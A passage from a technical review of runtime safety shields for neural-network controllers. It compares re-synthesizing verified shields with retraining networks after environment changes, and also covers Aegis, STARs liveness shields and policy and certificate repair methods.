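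Shi and colleagues argue more generally that a network without a safety guarantee can give the search inappropriate feedback and lead the program towards unsafe behaviour. This objection applies to the original environment too, but it is stronger after a change, when the network can be wrong for two reasons. Xiong and Jagannathan, who both co-wrote the 2019 paper, later reported that extracting linear controllers from a network works well only if the network's objective agrees with the safety objective. With more complex objectives, extraction often produced no controller that they could verify. For example, a network rewarded for keeping a robot above a certain speed is a poor model for a program that only has to keep the robot out of the unsafe region.

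The penalty for unsafe states is meant to correct such conflicts, but it can outweigh the imitation term in the score, as it did on the oscillator benchmark of Zhu and colleagues. The program is then safer than a faithful copy of the network but resembles the network less, which weakens the argument that the shield will seldom intervene.

Both groups of critics use the linear–quadratic regulator as a guide instead of the network. This standard method computes the linear controller with the lowest total cost, where the cost grows with the deviation of the state and the size of the actions. Xiong and Jagannathan randomly vary the costs and the dynamics to get a family of such controllers, then search for an order in which to use them, changing controller every few steps. Shi and colleagues start with one controller and compute the set of initial states from which it is safe. For the pendulum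 with the 30-degree limits, this set did not include the state with an angle of 20 degrees and a velocity of 20 degrees per second. They used states outside the set to adjust the controller until the set contained all the initial states.

The adjustment uses the environment's reward function instead of the network's actions. If the safety limits change, somebody has to update the reward, or it will encourage the program to respect the old limits. Shi and colleagues also replace the barrier certificate at runtime with a simpler rule. Their shield overrides the network when the network's action differs from the linear controller's by more than a threshold, which they choose by counting violations in simulation. They recorded no violations on eight systems, but their proof covers only the linear controller. With random thresholds, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 were unsafe. Zhu and colleagues'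 scheme is slower to compute, but its proof covers the network and shield together.

The network can still be a useful guide. When the pendulum's actions had to stay between −1 and 1, Zhu and colleagues found a program only with the network's help. Imitation is useful as long as the network's actions are roughly right for the new environment, and the designer usually has to run the search to find out whether they are.

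### Formal limits

The soundness theorem applies only if the algorithm finishes, and the algorithm can keep halving boxes forever if some initial state cannot be kept safe. Even when a solution exists, small boxes can require many programs. If each proof covered only its own box, and the boxes had to be half as wide as the initial set, the algorithm would need at least four programs for a system with two variables and at least 65,536 for one with sixteen. Invariants often extend well beyond their boxes, so the algorithm can need far fewer programs in practice.

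**Templates.** The program template has to contain a safe program, and the invariant template has to contain a proof that the program is safe. Shi and colleagues tried certificates of degree 1 in the method of Zhu and colleagues, and the search did not converge. For the pendulum, no such certificate exists. The certificate E must be positive at unsafe states and zero or negative at initial states. The upright position is an initial state halfway between two unsafe states, and a linear function that is positive at both unsafe states is also positive halfway between them. More computing time or halving does not change this.

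The sum-of-squares step needs polynomial dynamics, which come from Taylor expansions whose accuracy changes with the environment. At 30 degrees, the third-order expansion of sin η gives 0.4997 instead of 0.5, which is far more accurate than at the old limit of 90 degrees. Widening the limits would make the approximation worse. Some physical changes have no good polynomial description. Dry friction, for example, reverses direction abruptly when the motion does.

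The proof covers only the discrete-time model, but the machine moves continuously. Suppose the one-dimensional system is the Euler approximation of a machine with ṡ = 4s + u, where the controller holds each action for 0.1 seconds. Under the program u = −23s, the approximation gives s′ = −0.9s, so the state changes sign and shrinks at each step, and E(s) = s² − 1 satisfies all three barrier conditions. But the exact solution of the differential equation gives s′ ≈ −1.34s. Starting from 0.5, the machine swings further out at each step and passes 1.5 on the fourth.

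A controller that acts every 0.01 seconds would remove this discrepancy, since the approximate and exact factors would then be 0.81 and about 0.806. Another remedy, from Xiong and Jagannathan, is to treat the approximation error as part of the bounded noise in the model, so that the proof covers it. The error bound must hold for the new environment, and one worked out for the old plant parameters may be too small. It must also account for motion between control instants, because a state that is inside the limits at two consecutive instants can briefly cross them in between.

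## How long re-synthesis takes compared with retraining

The evidence that synthesizing a new shield takes much less time than training a new network comes from four measurements made in 2019. Zhu and colleagues trained neural policies for a pendulum, a self-driving car and a cartpole, a moving cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright. They then changed one feature of each environment, kept the network and reran the synthesis algorithm. To test the result, they put the old network through 1,000 simulated runs in the changed environment, each lasting 50 simulated seconds (5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds).

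| Change in the environment | Synthesis of the new shield | Unsafe runs without the shield | Interventions with the shield | 1,500 s ÷ synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole 0.15 m longer | 239 s | 3 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 581 s | 77 | 8,748 | 2.6 |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 483 s | 76 | 7,060 | 3.1 |
| Self-driving car, new obstacle to avoid | 392 s | 203 | 108,320 | 3.8 |

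The new shields prevented all the unsafe runs. The ratios in the last column are calculated from two figures from the experiment. The true ratios may be higher, because Zhu and colleagues report that these networks needed at least 1,500 seconds of training to converge. Re-synthesis saved at least 15 minutes for the heavier pendulum and at least 21 minutes for the cartpole. Zhu and colleagues claim an advantage only where the environment changes slightly. All four changes are slight except perhaps the obstacle, which made the old network unsafe in a fifth of its runs.

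### What the 1,500 seconds measure

The 1,500 seconds is the training time for the networks in the original environments. Zhu and colleagues did not time training in a changed environment, so the ratios assume that a network for the heavier pendulum takes as long to train as one for the original pendulum. That is plausible if the designer starts from random weights. But the old network can already balance the original pendulum, and continuing its training in a simulator with the heavier pendulum might take much less time.

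If the original training took exactly 1,500 seconds, continued training would be faster than re-synthesis if it took less than 16 percent of that time for the cartpole, 26 percent for the car, 32 percent for the longer pendulum and 39 percent for the heavier one. If continued training took a quarter of the original time, re-synthesis would be faster only for the cartpole.

The size of the networks also affects the ratios. The two hidden layers had 1,200 and 900 neurons in this experiment, compared with 240 and 200 in the pendulum network from the main experiments. For the pendulum, that is about 1.08 million weights instead of 49,000. Zhu and colleagues chose larger networks to make sure that each policy was near optimal in its original environment, which is sensible, but it also lengthened the training that they compared with synthesis. The smaller networks for the same three systems took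 962 to 990 seconds to train. With those times in place of 1,500 seconds, the ratios fall to 4.1 for the cartpole, 2.5 for the car, 2.0 for the longer pendulum and 1.7 for the heavier one. These ratios slightly understate the advantage of re-synthesis, because the search would also run faster with a smaller network to query.

Zhu and colleagues report a single time for each change, with no measure of spread. Training starts from random weights and the synthesis algorithm searches at random, so both times would vary between runs. With four measurements and no repeats, it is impossible to tell whether the gap between 2.6 and 3.1 for the two pendulums is due to chance.

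The experiments ran on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-8700 processor and 64 GB of memory, and the description includes no graphics processor. Newer hardware would change the ratio between re-synthesis and retraining times if it sped up one more than the other.

However, this comparison omits the time needed to build a shield for the retrained network, which comes without a proof. A designer who wants a guarantee needs that shield too. For the heavier pendulum, re-synthesis takes 581 seconds, while retraining takes 1,500 seconds plus a synthesis of similar length. Re-synthesis alone is therefore always faster, however fast the training is. Retraining can save time only if the designer trusts the new network without a shield, and the main experiments give little reason to do so, since eight of the 15 networks had unsafe runs in the environment where they were trained.

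### The fifteen benchmarks with smaller networks

The main experiments measured the time needed to build a first shield. These times are still relevant after the environment changes, because the algorithm does not use the old program or invariant and so does the same work to build a replacement.

Five of the benchmarks (satellite, DC motor, tape, magnetic pointer and suspension) are linear systems. The biology benchmark models glucose and insulin in diabetic patients, and the data centre benchmark models three server racks that heat one another. In the platoon benchmarks, four or eight cars must keep a safe distance from each other. The oscillator has two variables, and its filter adds 16 more.

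| Benchmark | State variables | Programs in the shield | Training | Synthesis | Training ÷ synthesis | Unsafe runs without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 | 1 | 957 s | 160 s | 6.0 | 0 |
| DC motor | 3 | 1 | 944 s | 68 s | 13.9 | 0 |
| Tape | 3 | 1 | 980 s | 42 s | 23.3 | 0 |
| Magnetic pointer | 3 | 1 | 992 s | 85 s | 11.7 | 0 |
| Suspension | 4 | 1 | 960 s | 41 s | 23.4 | 0 |
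| Biology | 3 | 1 | 978 s | 168 s | 5.8 | 0 |
| Data centre cooling | 3 | 1 | 968 s | 168 s | 5.8 | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 990 s | 67 s | 14.8 | 182 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 962 s | 1,107 s | 0.87 | 60 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 4 | 990 s | 998 s | 0.99 | 47 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 1 | 990 s | 185 s | 5.4 | 61 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 895 s | 183 s | 4.9 | 36 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 1,160 s | 609 s | 1.9 | 8 |
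| 8-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,165 s | 1,217 s | 0.96 | 40 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 1 | 1,023 s | 618 s | 1.7 | 371 |

Synthesis took longer than training for the pendulum, the cartpole and the 8-car platoon, though the cartpole difference is only 8 seconds and could easily be chance. The median ratio of training time to synthesis time is 5.8, but seven of the eight benchmarks with a ratio above 5.5 are the simplest ones, whose networks were never unsafe in simulation and whose shields never had to intervene. Among the eight systems whose networks did have unsafe runs, the ratio was above 5.5 only for the quadcopter and below 2 for five of the others.

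Training times range only from 895 to 1,165 seconds across the benchmarks, while synthesis times differ by a factor of 30. Whether re-synthesis is faster than retraining therefore depends mostly on how hard the synthesis search is, which a designer cannot predict from the number of state variables. The pendulum has only two state variables, but its shield took longer to build than the shield for the oscillator, which has 18.

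### What makes a search expensive

Re-synthesis was slow for the pendulum because one linear program was not enough. Zhu and colleagues declared every angle of more than 23 degrees unsafe, only three degrees beyond the widest starting angle in their running example. The resulting shield has three programs. The first two respond to the state with almost the same strength, and the third responds about one and a half times as strongly as the first. Each program needs its own random search and proof. The algorithm tries a smaller box of initial states only after a larger one fails, so the total time includes failed attempts.

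This matters for the four changed environments because each of their shields has only one program. The description of that experiment does not repeat the pendulum's angle limit, so it is unclear whether the task was easier than the one that needed three programs. If the heavier pendulum had also needed three, at 581 seconds each, synthesis would have taken 1,743 seconds, longer than the minimum training time of 1,500 seconds. This is a rough estimate because some programs may take longer to find than others. The cartpole's shield had one program after the change, which took 239 seconds to synthesize, and four in the main experiments, which took 998 seconds.

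The proof also gets harder as the number of state variables and the degree of the invariant grow. The table shows this with the full results of Zhu and colleagues' test of different degrees, which had a limit of two hours per case. The third column gives the number of coefficients for each case, which is (n + d)!/(n! d!) for a polynomial of degree d in n variables.

| Benchmark | Degree | Coefficients | Verification | Interventions | Extra running time |
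|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2 variables) | 2 | 6 | none within 2 hours | – | – |
| | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving (4 variables) | 2 | 15 | none within 2 hours | – | – |
| | 4 | 70 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon (16 variables) | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
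| | 8 | 735,471 | none within 2 hours | – | – |

For the pendulum and the car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 adds about one second to the proof time. For the platoon, the same increase multiplies the number of coefficients by about 150, and the solver did not finish. Higher degrees allow larger invariants and so fewer interventions, but the shield has to evaluate a longer polynomial at every step. For the car, degree 8 removed only 4 percent of the interventions and almost quadrupled the extra running time.

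The synthesis times leave out failed searches, which can run until the two-hour limit. They all come from searches with degree 4, which worked for every benchmark. A designer who tries degree 2 first for the pendulum, hoping for a faster proof and a lighter shield, can wait 7,200 seconds without getting a result. That is almost five times the minimum training time of the large networks. The same would happen if the environment changed and the degree that used to work no longer did.

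Subtracting the verification times from the synthesis times would not show how long the search for a program takes by itself, because the two tables are not comparable. The pendulum's shield intervened 65 times in the main experiments and 40,542 times here, and the car's shield 236 times and 128,851 times, so the conditions must have differed. Zhu and colleagues say that for the simplest benchmarks, whose networks were never unsafe, most of the synthesis time went into querying the network for its actions. In those cases, a larger network would slow synthesis but not the proof, which concerns only the program. That the proof would not slow down is the best reason to expect the advantage of re-synthesis to grow with the size of the network, provided that the system has few enough state variables for the solver.

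### The same method on another machine, and a faster one

Shi and colleagues report the only other substantial set of timings for this method. In the 2025 revision of their paper, they ran the 2019 algorithm and their own, Aegis, ten times on each of eight systems and reported the averages. They trained a separate network for each system, using the same learning algorithm and default settings as Zhu and colleagues.

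Aegis gets much of its speed from avoiding the polynomial solver. It fits a linear model to the dynamics by changing each state variable and the action very slightly and recording how the state's rate of change responds. It can then check its linear–quadratic controller, and each adjusted version, by linear programming, which is much easier than the semidefinite programming used to find a barrier certificate.

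| System | Network size (millions) | 2019 method | Aegis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.4 | 28 s | 14 s | 2.0 |
| Pendulum, 1.0 m long | 7 | 439 s | 85 s | 5.2 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m long | 7 | 676 s | 254 s | 2.7 |
| Cartpole, smaller network | 0.7 | 395 s | 118 s | 3.3 |
| Cartpole, larger network | 7 | 503 s | 222 s | 2.3 |
| Self-driving, 2.0 m limit | 0.7 | 281 s | 43 s | 6.5 |
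| Self-driving, 1.5 m limit | 0.7 | 226 s | 46 s | 4.9 |
| 4-car platoon | 7 | 149 s | 117 s | 1.3 |
| Average | | 337 s | 112 s | 3.0 |

The reduction by a factor of 3.0 is the ratio of the two averages. On individual systems, the factor ranges from 1.3 to 6.5, and the difference is statistically significant for all eight. Shi and colleagues give the network sizes in neurons but presumably mean weights, because three fully connected layers with 7 million neurons in total would have more than ten trillion weights, far too many for the server they used.

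They conclude that Aegis's synthesis time stays relatively stable as networks grow, while that of the 2019 method rises significantly. The two cartpole systems, which differ only in the network, do not fit this conclusion well. With a network ten times larger, the 2019 method took 108 seconds longer, an increase of only 27 percent, and Aegis took 104 seconds longer, an increase of 88 percent. Aegis never uses the network to find its controller, but it runs the network in simulation to set the switching threshold, which probably explains why its time depends on the network at all.

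The pendulums come closest to a test of changed plant parameters. The two have the same network size and safety limits, but one is 50 percent longer. The 2019 method took 54 percent longer for the longer pendulum, and Aegis took three times as long. For the car, a narrower limit on its distance from the centre of the road hardly changed Aegis's time, and the 2019 method was faster with it. However, each system had a network trained for it, so these pairs don't test a search guided by a network trained in another environment. Shi and colleagues also don't report training times, so the speed-up over retraining can't be calculated from their figures.

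A synthesis time measured in one set-up is a poor guide to the time in another. The 2019 algorithm took 609 seconds for the 4-car platoon in its original evaluation and 149 seconds in the later one. For the cartpole it took 998 seconds originally and 395 later, but for the car it took 185 seconds originally and 281 or 226 later. The computers, networks and safety limits all differed. The four timings for changed environments could probably have been two or three times higher or lower in another set-up, and that variation is about as large as the advantage they are meant to establish for the pendulum.

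A limited search found no later study that repeats the 2019 test, which ran an old network in a changed environment and timed re-synthesis against retraining. Such a study may exist, but for now the four measurements from 2019 are the direct evidence.

### Whether the faster shield carries the same guarantee

Part of Aegis's speed comes from proving less. Its proof covers only the linear controller, not the complete system, in which the network acts most of the time. The safety of the complete system depends on the threshold λ, the largest difference between the network's action and the controller's that the shield tolerates. Aegis chooses λ by Bayesian optimization, a method that keeps a cheap statistical estimate of how good each untried threshold would be, so that it has to run the expensive simulations for only a few of them. The threshold it looks for minimizes

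log(V + 1) − V*/(I + 1)

Here V is the number of safety violations in the simulations, I is the number of interventions, and V* is the number of interventions that prevented a violation. The formula favors thresholds with few violations and few unnecessary interventions, but it does not put safety strictly first. A threshold with no violations scores about −0.1 if 10 percent of its interventions are necessary. With natural logarithms, a threshold with one violation scores 0.69 − 0.9, or about −0.2, if 90 percent of its interventions are necessary. The second threshold has the lower and therefore better score, so the formula does not guarantee the clean record Aegis had in the experiments.

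The gap matters more when the environment changes. Suppose λ is 2 in the one-dimensional system with the program u = −3s and unsafe states beginning at ±1.5. The network's action can then differ from the program's by at most 2, which shifts the next state by at most 0.2. With θ = 1, the next state is at most 0.8s + 0.2, so a system that starts at 0.5 never gets past 1. If θ rises to 2.5, the next state can be as large as 0.95s + 0.2, and a network that always pushes outwards as hard as the threshold allows takes the system from 0.5 to 1.56 in seven steps. The program by itself is still safe at θ = 2.5, and so is a shield with the old barrier certificate and an updated prediction. If the shield uses a threshold, however, the designer has to repeat the tuning, and tuning will not reveal the problem if the simulations don't include a network that pushes outwards for seven steps in a row.

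The calculation also suggests a remedy. The threshold limits how far the network can depart from the program, so one can treat the difference as a bounded disturbance and prove the program safe under it. For θ = 2.5, this would allow any threshold up to 0.75. Shi and colleagues do not give such a proof, and it would add to the synthesis time.

Aegis also requires a safe region defined by linear inequalities that all hold at once, such as an angle below one limit and a speed below another. Its linear programs need this region to be convex, so it cannot handle a safe region with a hole in it, such as a road with an obstacle in the middle. Shi and colleagues attribute the same restriction to the 2019 method, but that seems too strong. A barrier certificate can treat each unsafe region separately, and its solver needs convexity in the unknown coefficients rather than in the shape of the safe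 region. The slower 2019 method may therefore be the only one of the two that can handle a change like the self-driving car's new obstacle.

### Minutes of solving against hundredths of a second

The shortest of the four synthesis times, 239 seconds, equals 23,900 control steps of 0.01 seconds. The longest equals 58,100 steps, or more than eleven complete simulated runs. The fastest result in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, 14 seconds for the quadcopter, would still equal 1,400 steps. An unstable system leaves much less time than that. In the one-dimensional example with θ = 4, the old program takes the state from 0.5 to the unsafe region in twelve steps.

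Re-synthesis is therefore practical when the machine is stopped or the change is planned. An engineer can wait ten minutes for a new shield after fitting a heavier load to a Segway in the workshop, or before a lower speed limit takes effect. If the load shifts while the machine is moving, both ten minutes and 25 minutes are too long, so the speed-up over retraining makes no practical difference.

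Some shields change during operation. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a monitor that observes the environment and the controller at runtime, and a synthesis procedure that updates an abstract model and computes a new shield every t time units. The first model treats all changes in the environment as equally likely, and later models reflect the monitor's observations. Each computation must finish within t, and until it does, the system runs under a shield for an older model. With the synthesis times above, t would have to be several minutes for a pendulum.

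### The human work

These timings exclude the work of writing down the new dynamics and the new unsafe states, which someone has to do before either method can start. Retraining in simulation requires most of the same information because the simulator has to represent the changed machine. The added time lowers the ratio between the two methods but doesn't change the number of minutes saved. If this work takes an hour for the heavier pendulum, retraining takes 5,100 seconds in total and re-synthesis takes 4,181, so the ratio drops from 2.6 to 1.2.

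Re-synthesis and retraining each require some work of their own. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable template may need domain knowledge, but their tool reduces the burden because the user does not have to write the program's conditional statements and can specify the invariant by giving only an upper bound on its degree. Aegis needs no polynomial template, but the user must specify how heavily the linear–quadratic regulator penalizes deviations and actions, and Shi and colleagues leave open how to choose these penalties. A designer who retrains after a change in the safety limits has to revise the reward and may have to try several versions before the network learns to respect the new limits. Zhu and colleagues describe their larger networks as harder to train in general, which suggests that training also needs human attention.

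The human work differs most when retraining or re-synthesis fails. After a poor training run, the designer still has a network whose simulated runs show where it goes wrong, but if the solver finds no certificate, the designer has no shield and little information about the cause. Each further attempt can run until the designer's time limit. The synthesis times above all come from successful searches, so they don't measure how long it takes to get from a first failure to a working shield.

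## Keeping a neural policy trained for the old environment

Fast re-synthesis is useful only if the old network still controls the machine well with its new shield. Zhu and colleagues claim that new shields work "without requiring retraining of the network, under reasonable changes to the environment". This could mean only that the system stays safe with the old network, or also that it still performs its task. The proof supports only the first reading, since a correct shield would keep the system safe even if the network had random weights and could not perform the task.

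Zhu and colleagues argue that after a change such as the Segway's tighter limits, the old network still approximates the desired behaviour, whereas retraining would have to teach it to avoid actions that used to be safe. To measure the network's contribution in the original environments, they counted the steps the system takes to reach a steady state. The shielded network took fewer steps than the program alone in all 15 benchmarks. The program needed 1.03 times as many steps for the DC motor, 3.5 times as many for the self-driving car, and a median of 1.4 times as many across the benchmarks.

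Keeping the old network makes sense if it retains some of this advantage after the change. The results for the four changed environments don't show whether it does, because they include unsafe runs, interventions and running time but not the number of steps to a steady state.

### When the old behaviour no longer fits

The one-dimensional system s′ = s + 0.1(θs + u) shows what can go wrong. Suppose its task is to bring s to zero, and the old network learned to output −3s when θ was 1. Suppose also that for each new θ, re-synthesis finds the program u = −(θ + 2)s. This program takes s to 0.8s, so the certificate E(s) = s² − 1 proves it safe. The old network then runs behind this new shield, whose model of the dynamics is correct, starting from s = 0.5.

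| New θ | Effect of the old network | Steps with an intervention | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s′ = 0.8s | 0% | Approaches zero |
| 2.9 | s′ = 0.99s | 0% | Approaches zero slowly |
| 3.1 | s′ = 1.01s | 4% | Stays between 0.79 and 1 |
| 4 | s′ = 1.1s | 30% | Stays between 0.73 and 1 |
| 7 | s′ = 1.4s | 60% | Stays between 0.57 and 1 |

At θ = 4, the network multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step until the next step would take it past 1. The program then multiplies it by 0.8 once, which undoes about 2.3 steps of growth, and the network goes back to multiplying it by 1.1. The program therefore acts in about 30 percent of the steps for as long as the machine runs.

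The network succeeds at θ = 2.9 and fails at θ = 3.1, so a slight change can make a network fail if it had little margin left. Control also gets worse before any intervention occurs. At θ = 2.9, the network takes 390 steps to bring the state from 0.5 to 0.01, compared with 18 at θ = 1.

From θ = 3.1 upwards, the system would do better without the network. The program alone would bring the state to 0.01 in 18 steps, but as a shield it acts for one step at a time and then returns control to the network. Zhu and colleagues also extended their method to programs that guarantee stability, meaning that the system settles down, but that guarantee covers the program running alone. In the table, the program is stable at every θ, yet the shielded system fails to settle in three of the five cases.

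The number of interventions is a poor measure of how well the network controls the system. At θ = 3.1, the shield passes 96 percent of the network's actions, yet the system never completes its task. In the two changed pendulum environments of Zhu and colleagues, the shield intervened in fewer than 0.2 percent of steps, which is encouraging but does not show that the rod settled near the vertical. An ordinary network cannot correct such a failure while it runs, because its weights are fixed and it receives only the current state, though a network trained to adapt to hidden parameters might.

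### Corrections that lead to more corrections

A shield corrects one action at a time without changing the network. If the network's action is unsafe in one state, it is probably also unsafe in a nearby state, and the system rarely moves far in a step of 0.01 seconds. Zhu and colleagues saw this with the 8-car platoon, where the program had to correct several actions in a row before the platoon reached states in which the network could drive safely.

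Without the shield, 40 of the platoon's 1,000 runs were unsafe. The shield intervened 1,080 times, an average of 27 per run if all the interventions fell in those 40 runs. Zhu and colleagues found that every state in which it intervened was unsafe, so it was not overcautious.

The oscillator was a harder case because the network often moved back and forth across the safety boundary. The shield intervened 93,703 times, which added 21 percent to the running time. About a quarter of these interventions did not prevent an unsafe decision, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the search's large penalty for unsafe states.

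Both networks were running in the environments they were trained in, so a shield can intervene repeatedly even when the environment hasn't changed. But a change can make the interventions permanent. The platoon eventually reached states that its network could handle, whereas in the one-dimensional system with θ = 4 the network is wrong in every state except zero, so the shield never stops intervening.

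An engineer can break this cycle by counting interventions and permanently handing control to the program once there are too many. This is safe because the proof covers the program from any state in the invariant. The machine then performs only as well as the program, which in the benchmarks usually did somewhat worse than the shielded network and sometimes much worse.

### A safe system that never finishes its task

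A shield that enforces only safety can also keep a machine from finishing its job. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that should not drop a parcel but should also deliver it. A robot that holds the parcel forever without moving meets the safety requirement but not the liveness requirement.

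The barrier conditions do not require progress. In the self-driving benchmark with the new obstacle, the shield prevented every collision, but Zhu and colleagues do not report whether the car got past the obstacle. If the network keeps steering towards the obstacle and the program keeps steering away from it, the car could remain in front of it without hitting it.

**Shields that enforce progress.** Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), a method by Anand and colleagues, enforce liveness as well as safety. They apply to systems with finitely many states and actions, and to policies that assign a probability to each action. The designer must know which states can follow each action, but doesn't need to know how likely those states are or how the reward works.

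An algorithm first turns the goal into a strategy template, which describes many successful strategies at once instead of prescribing one. The template has three parts:

- Unsafe actions, which the system must never take.
- Co-live actions, which the system may take only finitely often. An example is an action that moves a robot away from the only area where it can complete its job.
- Live groups. If the system keeps returning to the states where a group's actions are available, it must keep taking some action from that group.

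At each step, the shield sets the policy's probability for every unsafe action to zero. It lowers the probability of a co-live action by the enforcement parameter γ for each time the system has taken it, and raises the probability of a live-group action by γ for each visit to the group's states since the system last took one of the group's actions. The shield then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is no higher than a small threshold, and rescales again. An operator can change γ while the system is running.

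For example, suppose a policy stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves towards the goal with probability 0.1, and moving is in a live group. With γ = 0.1, ten visits without a move raise the probability of moving to 1.1/2 = 0.55. With γ = 1, one such visit is enough. If the threshold is 0.05, the shield rules out staying after 170 visits with γ = 0.1 and after 17 with γ = 1. Once the system moves, the count resets to zero.

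Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded system achieves the goal if it starts in a state from which the goal is achievable. If the goal is achievable from every state, the designer can also keep the reward as close to the original policy's as desired by making γ and the threshold small enough. For the long-run average reward, the system must also be able to travel back and forth between the rewarding states and the goal. With a small γ, however, the system may visit the goal only rarely.

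They measured this trade-off on 383 random grids in which a robot had learned to collect rewards and the shield made it keep returning to a target area. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. A higher γ led to more visits and a lower reward, and the effect was stronger when the target was far from the rewards. At a similar reward, the robot visited the target much more often with STARs than with randomness added to its policy, because random exploration only reaches the target by accident.

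STARs can take on a new goal without retraining by computing a template for the goal and combining it with the existing one. The guarantee still holds if the system can achieve all the goals together from its state at the time of the update. If an actuator fails permanently, the shield marks the corresponding actions as unsafe and resolves any conflicts this causes. If an action is only occasionally unavailable, the shield temporarily excludes it. The experiments do not include a failed actuator, so how well the old policy performs after such a failure is an open question.

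The computation time grows with the number of states. Anand and colleagues tested this on a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together, with between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the shield took up to about an hour, longer than any re-synthesis for the pendulum, car or cartpole. A designer who knows the goal in advance has to compute the shield only once.

Anand and colleagues also tried STARs on LunarLander, a standard simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land using its thrusters. They trained a policy for 50,000 steps to land safely anywhere, then placed a landing pad at a random position and used the shield to guide the lander to it. The simulation has eight state variables, but the shield used only the lander's horizontal and vertical position on a 60 × 60 grid and assumed that each thruster action moves the lander by one cell. The lander moves very differently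 in the simulation, so their proof does not cover this shield.

| Policy, 200 simulated runs | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was designed only to keep the lander from leaving the area or landing outside the pad. It tripled the share of successful landings but made them slower, probably because the lander still had to drift over the pad by chance. STARs also steered the lander towards the pad. The 87 percent that Anand and colleagues report is for a well-chosen γ, so a designer who has to guess γ for a new task may do worse.

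The lander is good evidence for keeping an old network when the goal changes. The network could land softly, a skill the grid model could not represent, and the shield steered the lander towards the pad. But the physics stayed the same. If the spacecraft became heavier or a thruster lost power, the network might no longer land softly, and steering towards the pad would not fix that.

### Changing the network after all

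If the old network needs constant correction, a designer can change it without training a new one from scratch. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, use the shield's corrections as training data. Their safety controller looks a fixed number of steps ahead and intervenes if the network's action would leave no safe sequence of actions. They point out that frequent switching between the two controllers can cause undesirable behaviour and reduce performance. It also takes a lot of computation, because each intervention can require solving two optimization problems on top of simulating the network's next few steps.

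In the simplest version of their method, the network and the safety controller run together and record the state and the final action at each step. Supervised learning then adjusts the network's weights to reproduce the recorded actions, including the safety controller's corrections. The process repeats, each time with all the data collected so far, until the safety controller stops intervening or the number of rounds reaches a limit. If the limit comes first, the repair is only partly successful.

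Fewer interventions need not mean better control, as the one-dimensional system with θ = 4 shows. Over a long run, the recorded action is −3s when the network acts and −6s when the program does. The best linear fit to this data outputs about −4.1s, which multiplies s by 0.99 at each step. One round of repair with a linear network ends the interventions and brings the state to zero, but getting from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 370 steps, compared with 18 for the program. A more flexible network could fit the data exactly and do worse. It would output −3s below 0.91 and −6s above it, so the state would keep cycling between 0.73 and 1, as it did before the repair, but with no interventions.

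Zhou and colleagues also have a more careful version, which generates new safe training runs as close as possible to what the original network would have done. They report that it is effective in several case studies, including simulated driving with only an approximate model of the car. It aims to preserve the original network's performance, which makes sense if the network was good at its task but occasionally unsafe. After a change in the dynamics, the old behaviour may itself be the problem, and staying close to it would then be the wrong aim.

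Repair also requires access to the network's weights, so it is not an option for a proprietary network. Nor does it prove that the network is safe. When the interventions stop, Zhou and colleagues have only statistical confidence in the network's safety, and that confidence grows with the number of runs. The designer should therefore keep the shield, which also makes it safe to repair the network while the machine is in use.

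**Repair near a new obstacle.** Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, prove the safety of the network itself, so their system needs no shield at runtime. Their method covers new unsafe regions but not changed dynamics. It starts with a network that already has a barrier certificate, which is itself a neural network, and draws a box around each new obstacle. Outside the box, the old policy and certificate stay as they are. Inside the box, the method tries three repairs in turn:

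1. It keeps the policy and changes only the last layer of the certificate, which is a linear programming problem.
2. It adjusts the policy and the last layer of the certificate together.
3. It retrains both, but only inside the box.

A final check ensures that the system cannot become unsafe by moving between the box and the rest of the state space.

Lv and colleagues tested this on four small control problems, including a pendulum and a car that has to climb a hill. For the first new obstacle, the first repair, which keeps the old policy unchanged, failed on all four, so the method had to change the policy each time. The old policies might have been unsafe near the obstacle, or the last layer might only have been too limited to prove them safe. The repaired policies and certificates then usually carried over to further obstacles without new training.

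The first repair took between 50 and 932 seconds in total. On the three problems where global retraining also succeeded, repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster than retraining, and Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3. After five new obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2 percent less reward on average than the original policy.

They also compared repair with shielding over 200 runs per configuration, and give these figures for the two benchmarks B1 and B2 with three new obstacles:

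| | B1, repaired | B1, shielded | B2, repaired | B2, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 54.59 | 51.30 | 94.70 | 93.05 |
| Success rate | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Interventions | none | 1,354 | none | 389 |
| Time for repair or for shielding | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | 115.4 s | 158.6 s |

Shielding earned 6 percent less reward than repair on B1 and 2 percent less on B2. The losses were small but grew with the number of obstacles. On B1, the shielded policy's reward fell from 56.14 with one obstacle to 51.30 with three, while interventions more than doubled. Lv and colleagues do not say how many of the failed runs were collisions and how many did not finish.

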